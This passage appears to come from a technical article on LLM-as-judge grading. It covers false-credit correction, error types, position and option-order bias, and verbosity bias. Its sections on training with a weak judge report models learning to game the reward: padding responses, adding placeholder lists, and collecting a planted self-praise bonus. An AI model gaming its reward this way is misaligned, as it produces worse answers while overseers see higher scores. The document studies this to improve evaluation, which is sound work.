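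If the evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the coverage score. Suppose the judge recognizes 95% of the points that a response makes and gives false credit for 20% of the points that it doesn't make. The observed score combines correct credit with false credit:

> observed score = true score × 0.95 + (1 − true score) × 0.20

If the observed score is 0.50, solving for the true score gives

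> corrected score = (observed score − false credit rate) / (share of true points found − false credit rate)
>
> = (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.40

As a check, suppose the response makes 40 of 100 required points. The judge credits 38 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60, for a total of 50. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test.

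Pradeep and colleagues' data allow a small test of the formula. On the edited lists, GPT-4o credited 67% of the points that assessors credited and 5% of the rest. On the handwritten lists, it gave full credit for 24.6% of points. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the edited lists raises it to 31.4%, much closer to the assessors' 33.6%. The figure rises because GPT-4o missed more points than it wrongly credited.

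The error rates are estimates too, so the corrected score needs a wider confidence interval than the observed one. If T is the corrected score, the variance is approximately

> [variance of observed score + (1 − T)² × variance of false credit rate + T² × variance of share found] / (share found − false credit rate)²

Suppose the observed 0.50 comes from 2,000 judge marks, and the error rates come from human marks on 100 covered points and 100 missing ones. If the marks are independent, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from 0.33 to 0.47. Treating the error rates as exact would give 0.37 to 0.43, which is too narrow. Even with unlimited judge marks, the interval would still be about 0.33 to 0.47, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human sample. In this example, the best way to narrow the interval is to have people check more missing points.

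Marks on the same question aren't independent, so an interval that accounts for this should be even wider. One way to estimate it is to recompute the score on many random samples of whole questions, as Lin did for agreement between judges.

The formula assumes strict matching and equally weighted points. For half credit or other weights, the evaluator can add the average difference between human and judge scores on the sample to the judge's score. With half credit, for example, adding the 2.3-point difference from the edited lists to GPT-4o's total on the handwritten lists brings it within half a point of the assessors' total.

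Using the same error rates for every system leaves the ranking unchanged, since the formula applies the same linear adjustment to every score. But the judge may give false credit to some systems more often than to others. Suppose System A has an observed score of 0.50 and System B has 0.48, and the judge finds 95% of the points that each makes. If the false credit rate is 20% for A and 10% for B, the corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.45, and B moves ahead. To detect this, people have to mark enough missing points from each system to estimate its false credit rate separately.

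## Points credited that the response does not make

Suppose a required point is that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, and the response says only that ibuprofen, like any drug, has side effects. A judge may mark the point covered because the sentence is about the right drug and subject. This false credit is the typical error of grading with a list, because the judge checks the response for each listed point, and a response on the right topic nearly always contains something close to it.

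Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured this error on answers whose contents were known. Zhu assembled 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, with a list of ten points for each question. Each missing point had a 65% chance of being replaced by a decoy, a sentence of similar length that made a different claim about the same subtopic. On the 180 answers for which it returned readable marks, Claude Haiku 4.5 credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of the points that were present. If it credited missing points only where there was a decoy, it accepted about one decoy in six. The errors raised the average score by about half a point out of ten.

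### How much judges differ

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, compared judges before choosing two of them to train models with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. Each candidate judge then marked the answers against a list, and the researchers compared its marks with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The percentages are shares of all marks:

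| Judge | Medicine: false credit | Medicine: missed credit | Science: false credit | Science: missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every judge wrongly credited more points than it overlooked, partly because the answers left out most of the points. Another sample of medical answers from the same model earned only about 30% of the available credit. If that also held here, GPT-5 credited about 6% of the missing points and Qwen3-30B-A3B about half. GPT-4o-mini credited about 15% of the missing points, but it also overlooked more than a fifth of the points that the answers did make.

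The panel also makes mistakes. Measured against about 3,200 marks by medical experts, its members had macro-F1 scores of about 80 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B also scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76. These two judges differed by only four points but had very different effects when Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with them.

### Three kinds of near miss

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from these training runs in which the judge credited a point and all three panel members rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and described in one sentence what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into types. The examples below are invented, and all concern whether someone with high blood pressure can take ibuprofen.

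| What the judge accepted | Share of cases | Point on the list | What the response says |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of a compound point | 32.9% | Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make blood pressure drugs less effective | "Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure." |
| Too few items | 3.1% | Names at least three side effects | "It can cause heartburn and swelling." |
| A claim that the response only implies | 17.9% | Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | "Be careful with ibuprofen if your blood pressure is high." |
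| A claim without the required reason or qualifier | 16.6% | Says to take it for only a few days, because longer use can harm the kidneys | "Take it for only a few days." |
| A related idea | 8.3% | Ibuprofen can damage the kidneys | "Ibuprofen can make your body retain fluid." |
| The broad topic alone | 21.1% | Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding | "Like any drug, ibuprofen has side effects." |

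In the first two rows (36.0% of the cases), the response makes only part of a compound point. In the next two (34.6%), the judge treats something the response only implies or omits as stated. In the last two (29.4%), the judge matches the point at the wrong level of detail.

These types overlap. For example, "Take it for only a few days, because longer use can harm the kidneys" could also count as a compound point, so the exact shares depend on how a model sorted the borderline cases. But the shares were nearly the same in medicine and science, early and late in training, and for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B.

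Better instructions may not prevent the most common type of error, which is crediting a compound point when the response omits part of it. The prompt already told both judges to mark a criterion as met only if the response met all of its parts, yet this type still made up a third of the errors.

### What training does to the errors

Training a model on a judge's scores lets it adapt to the judge, which the systems being graded have usually had no chance to do in ordinary grading. Mahmoud and colleagues' model wrote 16 responses to each question, the judge marked them against the list, and the training algorithm made the model more likely to write responses like the higher-scoring ones. If vague sentences about side effects earn credit for specific points, the model will learn to write more of them.

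Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately in medicine and in science, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge (the weak judge) and once with GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the points that the judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
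|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit in medicine was eventually false. These estimates are conservative because credit counted as false only if all three panel members rejected the point. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

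The share can rise without the model exploiting the judge, because a model that has learned the easier points earns less genuine new credit, and marks that flip at random make up more of what remains. In medicine, though, the weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. In a separate test on HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

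*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The study also comes from Scale AI and also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, so it isn't fully independent. On medical questions from outside the training set, GPT-4o-mini's score for the model climbed to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never scored the same responses above 31%, and its scores began to fall after about step 240. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false credit, and it denied credit that Claude gave on at most 3.1% of marks. Late in training, many responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

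These comparisons rely on the stronger judges being right. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem by adding a known flaw to the reward, such as a bonus for responses that praised themselves. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its score without the bonus stalled or fell.

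### A cheap judge can still be good enough

Training doesn't necessarily require the most accurate judge available. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 different judges on medical, legal and financial tasks, and had three frontier models grade the results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive judge, scored on average one percentage point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison.

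Agreement with the frontier models also didn't reliably predict which judge would train the best model. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model it trained scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. Very poor judges did harm, though. Training with LFM2 24B, whose F1 score was only 0.54, left the smallest model well below where it started.

One possible reason is that training depends on differences between responses to the same question. If a judge wrongly credits a point in all 16 responses, their ranking doesn't change and the model learns nothing from the error. False credit does harm when some ways of writing receive it more often than others, because the model can then learn to write that way. An overall agreement figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, and Plesner and colleagues didn't study which errors caused which results.

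### Higher scores for worse responses

The decline in response quality mentioned earlier happened during training with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel compared the original medical model's responses with the trained model's on 500 questions, once with the list and once without it. Both comparisons had a majority winner on 432 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of these when it had the list, and the original on 82% when it did not. On 304 of the 432, the panel chose the trained model with the list and the original without it.

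The judges without the list also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which put it at a disadvantage with the judges. The judges were told to rate conciseness and to score a long response with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. They also scored factual correctness by the number of errors, so a response with twice as many claims would score lower even if the same share of them were false. The ratings therefore don't show that the trained model became less accurate per claim, though more false claims are still worse for a patient.

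Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the lists caused the decline. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried about 90% of the weight, and criteria that require avoiding errors and other faults carried only 9%. During training, responses satisfied more of the first kind, up from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share satisfied of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A model can raise its reward by adding material, and it loses little if some of that material is wrong or irrelevant.

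The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same question at eight stages of training. Longer responses tended to satisfy more of the criteria that require something to be present (a correlation of 0.53), but not more of the criteria about faults. Responses that satisfied more of the first kind also tended to contain more false claims (0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (-0.01). Length and coverage both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Testing the explanation would require training another model on lists that give more weight to faults and seeing whether its responses stay shorter and more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues leave this to future work. They also trained only one model per setting, and no person compared the two models' responses.

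HealthBench, whose lists put 22.5% of the weight on faults, gives the explanation some support. On 33% of its questions, down from 70%, judges with the list preferred the trained model while judges without it preferred the original. But the lists can't be the whole reason, because judges who never saw them also rated the trained model only 0.24 points below the original, perhaps because its responses on HealthBench had grown by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

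Training with a stronger judge still reduced the loss in quality. When GPT-5.4 rated overall quality without the list, its ratings in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### Judges that are too strict

When GPT-4o erred at TREC 2024, it mostly failed to credit points that NIST's assessors had credited. It credited only about 5% of the points that the assessors had not. Pradeep and colleagues caution that another model or prompt might behave differently.

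The available marks may explain some of the contrast. The judges used by Zhu and by Mahmoud and colleagues had to mark every near miss yes or no, whereas GPT-4o could mark it "partly covered", which receives no credit under strict matching. An evaluator could test this by having the same judge grade a sample twice, once with two marks available and once with three.

A judge can also be strict on one task and lenient on another. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared judges with human labels on 2,458 criteria for research reports and for logs of AI agents writing code. The judges' two main errors were accepting partial evidence as enough and adding requirements the criterion doesn't contain, such as a specific wording. GPT-5.4 tended to add requirements when it graded coding logs but accepted near matches in research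 reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on the logs and strict on the reports.

The best judges also made mistakes on mostly different criteria. For research reports, the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped by an average of only 16%. This is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that weak and strong judges make the same types of error, because two judges can both accept partial evidence on different points. A second judge from another company can therefore catch many of the first judge's errors.

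### Reducing false credit

The evaluator can first split compound points in the list, which removes the opportunity for the most common error but won't eliminate partial matches. Peng and colleagues had already removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, and accepting partial evidence was still one of the two main errors. A response can omit a detail from even a single claim, such as a dose or an age group.

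Writing the required points as claims instead of topics also helps, and rewriting a few of them may be enough. In Zhu's experiment, five of the 130 points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. An evaluator can find such points by grouping the errors in a human-marked sample by point.

Requiring a quotation helps most when the response only implies a claim, because the judge then can't quote a sentence that states it. If a point still has two parts, the prompt should require a quotation for each. *SoK* proposes treating a quotation that a program can't find in the response as a system error, never as a deduction. Otherwise, a response could lose credit because the judge miscopied a sentence.

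Telling the judge to be strict is less dependable. Peng and colleagues tested an instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence. On coding logs, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On research reports, the changes for six judges ranged from a gain of 1.0 to a loss of 4.0. Majority voting among repeated marks from one judge mostly stopped helping after three to five votes, because voting can't correct errors that the judge makes every time.

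Adding points that deduct credit for faults addresses the problem that remained with the strong judge. A list for the ibuprofen question could deduct credit for recommending a dose above the limit on the packet, or for long passages about unrelated drugs. Specific faults like these are easier to grade than "contains no medically incorrect statements". Judges can make the same near-miss errors on these points, so a response can lose credit for a fault it only came close to committing.

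A stronger judge can also regrade a sample of the responses, which is affordable because the sample can be small. At Plesner and colleagues' prices, grading 100,000 HealthBench responses with Gemma 4 26B would cost about $45, and regrading 1,000 of them with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $133. If false credit is the only concern, the stronger judge needs to check only the points that the first judge credited. People should still grade some of the sample, because the two judges may make the same mistakes.

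During training, the evaluator needs to repeat this check regularly, because the error rate can change as the model learns. The training judge's own score is a poor guide to when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. They also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the model write responses with the list in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without seeing the list. This gap shrinks while the model is learning what the list requires. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the panel's peak.

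Yang and colleagues tried to make the list harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of its criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would earn credit every time. When they ignored about half of the criteria, the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training rose by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But in medicine, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit that Claude denied on 37% of all criteria, compared with 40% with the full list.

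## Position bias in pairs and in lists

A judge's verdict can also change when only the order of items in the prompt changes. Researchers first measured this position bias in pairwise comparison, where a judge may favor a response because it comes first or second. Grading one response against a list of required points avoids that problem, but the judge still chooses from a list of possible marks and often reads several points at once, and the order of the marks or the points can affect the result.

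### Swapping the two responses

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested three judges on the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so the two answers were similar. Each judge compared each pair in both orders, which is known as the swap test. If a judge picks the answer shown first both times, its verdict depends on position.

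| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining replies were unreadable. Claude-v1's bias was partly toward the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 gave consistent verdicts 56.2% of the time and favored the second answer more often than the first.

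To reduce the bias, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise declare a tie. This doubles the number of calls. Showing each pair once, in a random order, avoids the extra calls. Over many comparisons, both systems then benefit from the bias about equally often, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

The tie rule doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, the rule lowered agreement for all five judges tested. For example, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

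The rule of calling a tie when the two orders disagree can't help on a benchmark like LLMBar, where a tie is never the right answer. When a judge is right in only one order, the rule replaces a single comparison that had a chance of being right with a wrong verdict. On MT-Bench, people called some pairs ties, so the rule can turn a wrong verdict into a right one.

A better prompt can reduce the number of ties. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rule produced ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs under a minimal prompt and 12.5% under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria. Soumik attributes the drop to fewer disagreements between the two orders.

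### Measuring the bias

A judge may also change its verdict at random, which a single swap can't distinguish from position bias. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from Soumik's), therefore use three measures:

- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees the same prompt several times.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the same response wins in both orders.
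- Preference fairness shows the direction of the bias, from -1 (always the first response) to 1 (always the second).

For two responses, the formula for preference fairness simplifies to

> preference fairness = (pairs that favor the second position − pairs that favor the first position) / all pairs

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and gives consistent verdicts on 80. Of the other 20, it favors the first position on 15 and the second on 5. Its position consistency is 0.80 and its preference fairness is (5 − 15)/100, or −0.10. If the 20 pairs had split evenly, its preference fairness would be 0, but its position consistency would still be 0.80.

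Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark. Three of the judges show how much the results varied:

| Judge | Benchmark | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | DevBench | 0.97 | 0.83 | -0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
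| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DevBench | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | MT-Bench | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The judges usually gave the same verdict when the same prompt was repeated, so random variation explains little of the inconsistency. The bias also depended on the task. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost neutral on MT-Bench, but on DevBench GPT-4 favored the first response and Claude favored the second. A judge that passes the swap test on one kind of question may therefore fail it on another.

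Position bias was strongest when the two responses were close in quality, while response length had little effect. This is plausible, since position can more easily change the verdict when the difference in quality is small. But Shi and colleagues measure the quality gap in a way that exaggerates the pattern. Their measure is the distance of a system's win rate from 50%, and it counts each inconsistent pair as half a win. If 40% of pairs are inconsistent, the win rate can't exceed 80%, so a judge with low consistency can't show a large gap. The 2023 test is independent evidence for the pattern, because its answers were similar by design and even GPT-4 was consistent on only 65% of the pairs.

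### Why recent results differ

Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether position bias is still a problem. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 in five judges and calls it negligible. Norman and colleagues found a bias above 0.10 in both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) report that four judges comparing dictionary definitions chose the first one in 65.7% of 8,000 comparisons.

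These numbers are on different scales. Soumik subtracts the share of comparisons won by the second response from the share won by the first. Norman and colleagues measure how far the first response's share is from 50%. If the first response wins 60% of comparisons and the second wins 40%, the bias is 0.20 on Soumik's scale and 0.10 on Norman and colleagues'. Without ties, the dictionary result would be 0.31 on Soumik's scale and 0.16 on Norman and colleagues'.

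The two studies with smaller numbers also share five judges, so we can compare them directly. Soumik's figure is at most 0.04 for every judge in this table:

| Judge | Norman and colleagues' figure | The same figure on Soumik's scale, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.250 |

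Gemini 2.5 Flash appears more than six times as biased in one study as in the other. The most likely reason is that Soumik's test used two identical responses and allowed ties, so a judge could get a perfect score just by noticing that the texts matched. Norman and colleagues used real MT-Bench pairs, where the texts differ and the judge has to decide whether the difference matters. In the 2023 study, all the judges always called a tie on identical answers. They included Claude-v1, which favored the first of two similar answers 75% of the time, so Soumik's test would have found no bias in it.

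The dictionary result may be larger because definitions of the same word tend to be similar, which makes position matter more. It is also an average over four judges, which may differ from one another as much as the judges in the table do.

Newer judges are often, but not always, less biased. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Yet in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertisements, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges with no clear preference for either position. Most of the others favored the second version, while Llama-4-Maverick favored the first. Evaluators who use pairwise comparison should therefore run the swap test on real pairs from their own task, including some in which the two responses are close in quality.

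### The order of the possible marks

Choosing a score from a list of described options is a kind of multiple-choice question, so a judge that grades a single response may still favor an option because of its place in the list.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed a five-point scale so that the description of a 5 came first. This changed 20% to 46% of scores, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Replacing the numbers with letter grades, without changing the order, affected nearly as many scores. With GPT-4o, for example, reversing the scale changed 20% to 24% of scores and using letters changed 18% to 20%. Some of the changes may therefore come from a general sensitivity to the prompt rather than a preference for one position.

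*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of position by rotating the score options. Six openly available judges scored chatbot answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, stories from HANNA, and news summaries from SummEval. Each judge scored each item from 1 to 5 under ten orders of the options: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1) and the five rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.

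Across the ten orders, each score appears in each position exactly twice. A judge that gives a summary a 4 every time will therefore choose each position twice, or 20% of the time. This is true of any score, so the test works even if most of the summaries deserve a 4. On SummEval and HANNA, the judges chose the first and last positions this often:

| Judge | SummEval: first | SummEval: last | HANNA: first | HANNA: last |
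|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 13.9% | 29.3% |

On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option almost three times as often as the first. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral. On a scale listed from 1 to 5, a preference for the last option raises scores and a preference for the first lowers them.

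The bias was weaker on the chatbot answers. Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 26.2% of the time on MT-Bench and 25.1% on Vicuna Bench.

### Effects on ranking

Xu and colleagues also checked whether option order affects which response ranks first. For each prompt, they ranked four responses by their average score over the ten orders, then by their average over ten readings in the standard order. The top response differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it differed on 21% to 38%.

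Some of the changes may come from broken ties rather than bias. Repeated readings in one order give nearly the same whole number each time, so several of the four responses may tie for first place. Averaging over different orders produces fractions, which can break those ties. This would explain why the least biased judge changed so often. Either way, a single score in a fixed order is a poor basis for choosing the best of several similar responses.

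### Rotating three marks

With three marks (covered, partly covered and not covered), the same method needs six orders, which are all the possible ones. Suppose a response says that African rulers received "goods" for slaves, and the judge has to decide whether this makes the point about firearms. In this invented example, the judge has some preference for the first option:

| First option | Second option | Third option | Judge's mark | Position chosen |
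|---|---|---|---|---|
| covered | partly covered | not covered | covered | first |
| partly covered | not covered | covered | partly covered | first |
| not covered | covered | partly covered | partly covered | third |
| not covered | partly covered | covered | partly covered | second |
| partly covered | covered | not covered | partly covered | first |
| covered | not covered | partly covered | covered | first |

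The judge marks the point partly covered in four of the six orders, so that is the majority verdict. With half credit for partly covered points, the average is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/6, or 0.67. If the prompt always used the order in the top row, the point would get full credit.

A judge that ignored position and always answered "partly covered" would choose each position twice, but this judge chose the first position four times. One point is not enough to establish bias, but if the judge chose the first position much more than a third of the time over several hundred points, it would be biased.

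The evaluator can make fewer calls by using only the first three rows, where each mark still appears once in each position. With two marks, covered and not covered, two orders are enough.

### The order of the points

A judge that marks several points in one call also sees them in some order. Xu and colleagues tested a similar case by asking for scores on all of a dataset's criteria at once, six for HANNA and four for SummEval. They included a short description of each criterion but not of each score. They rotated the criteria and compared each one's average score across positions.

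Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, one for each combination of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. On HANNA, the same judge scored engagement 0.52 points above that criterion's average when it came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

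A judge that passes the first test can still fail this one. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which was nearly neutral about the order of the options, had average gaps of 0.25 and 0.30 points.

The effect could matter for reference lists because their order usually isn't random. AutoNuggetizer puts the vital points first, so if its judge marked early points more leniently, the score on vital points would be too high. The whole-list prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* also keeps the criteria in their original order. Marking one point per call removes this effect, though the order of the possible marks can still matter.

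### How many orders are enough

Averaging every mark over ten orders would be expensive, but a few orders give most of the benefit. Xu and colleagues measured how much averaging over different orders improved the correlation with human scores. Three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Reading the same order ten times gave only 8%, because the judges nearly always repeated their first answer.

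Ten random orders of the points did about as well as ten balanced ones, with no significant difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Random ordering is also easier to use on long lists, where a full rotation would take too many calls.

Reordering always evens out the effect of position, but it doesn't always bring scores closer to people's. Compared with ten readings in a fixed order, it significantly improved the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 cases, mainly for strongly biased judges. The correlation rose by about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B on both datasets with human scores, but it didn't improve for Qwen3.5-9B on HANNA. Removing a bias that raises every score by about the same amount barely changes the correlation.

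Changing the prompt helped less. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options left the bias almost unchanged, and presenting the options as prose made it about 20% stronger. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Changing the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) had no effect on the bias, and more reasoning effort didn't reliably reduce it.

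### What is known about yes-or-no marks

Most of these results come from quality scores, and nobody has run the same tests on judgments of whether a response covers each fact in a list. The nearest evidence is a version of Xu and colleagues' experiment with two options. Gemma-3-27B's bias was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time and the other 41%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the split was about 52% to 48%. Five of the six judges were more biased with two options than with five, and those same five were least biased with either three or five options.

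This doesn't necessarily mean three marks are better than two for a reference list. Xu and colleagues made the two-option scale by keeping only some of the five original descriptions. An average story might fit neither remaining description, which would leave the judge to guess. It is usually clearer whether a response says that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, so position may matter less. It could still matter when a response almost makes the required point and the judge is unsure.

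Results from other kinds of yes-or-no questions are mixed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests whether models stick to their own verdicts, found mostly small order effects. The exception was GPT-5-mini, whose answers to yes-or-no questions shifted by up to 23.3 percentage points toward the last-listed option, but which favored the first-listed option when it restated its verdict in its own words.

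A model may also favor the word "yes" wherever it appears. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates this bias from the effects of position and labels. Reversing the order of the options would cancel a preference for a position but not a preference for a word.

Shuffling the options once for each mark requires no extra judging, and Rao and Callison-Burch did this for their language-model judges. Suppose a judge ignores the response on 10% of marks and picks whichever option comes first. If "covered" always comes first, a response that makes 30% of the points will score 37% on average, and one that makes 70% will score 73%. With shuffled options, they will average 32% and 68%. Shuffling brings both scores closer to the correct values but leaves the gap between them at 36 points.

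A fixed order could also change the ranking if the judge relies on position mainly when it is unsure. A vague response with many near misses would then gain more from having "covered" listed first than a response that clearly makes some points and omits the rest. Shuffling the order would reduce this advantage.

To check for order effects, an evaluator can have the judge mark a sample of responses three times, twice with the same prompt and once with the points in reverse order. If 3% of marks change when the prompt stays the same and 8% change when the points are reversed, the order probably matters. The evaluator can then see whether points gain credit when they move toward the start or the end of the list. Repeating the test with the possible marks listed in reverse order and the points in their original order would separately measure the effect of the order of the marks.

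## Length and formatting

A long response can outscore a short one because the judge favors length, which is verbosity bias, or because it makes more of the points on the list, which is a real difference that a coverage score should detect. Either can make longer responses score higher, so a correlation between length and score isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### Longer answers that cover more

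Lin's exam study gives mixed evidence of strong verbosity bias. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, and for each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between +0.60 and +0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost the same average score, 87.5% and 86.8%, although Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230.

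An invented example shows how both results can hold. Two writers each answer one question three times, and an unbiased judge marks the answers against a list of 20 points:

| Writer | Length in characters | Points covered |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 180 | 10 |
| Terse | 220 | 12 |
| Terse | 290 | 20 |
| Wordy | 480 | 13 |
| Wordy | 520 | 14 |
| Wordy | 560 | 15 |

Over the six answers, the rank correlation between length and points is 0.66. Each writer's more complete answers are longer, and the two weakest answers are also the two shortest. But both writers average 14 points, even though the wordy writer uses more than twice as many characters per point. A judge that rewarded length itself would have given the wordy writer a higher average.

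Similarly, in Lin's averages, Luna's scores improved as its reasoning effort rose, but the length of its answers hardly changed. With both models at high effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Sonnet's, which averaged 538.

This is good evidence against a large bonus for length, but it can't rule out a small one. No person graded the answers, so Sonnet's could have been slightly worse than Luna's and scored the same only because they were longer. Even the longer answers were short compared with a typical chatbot response, let alone a research report.

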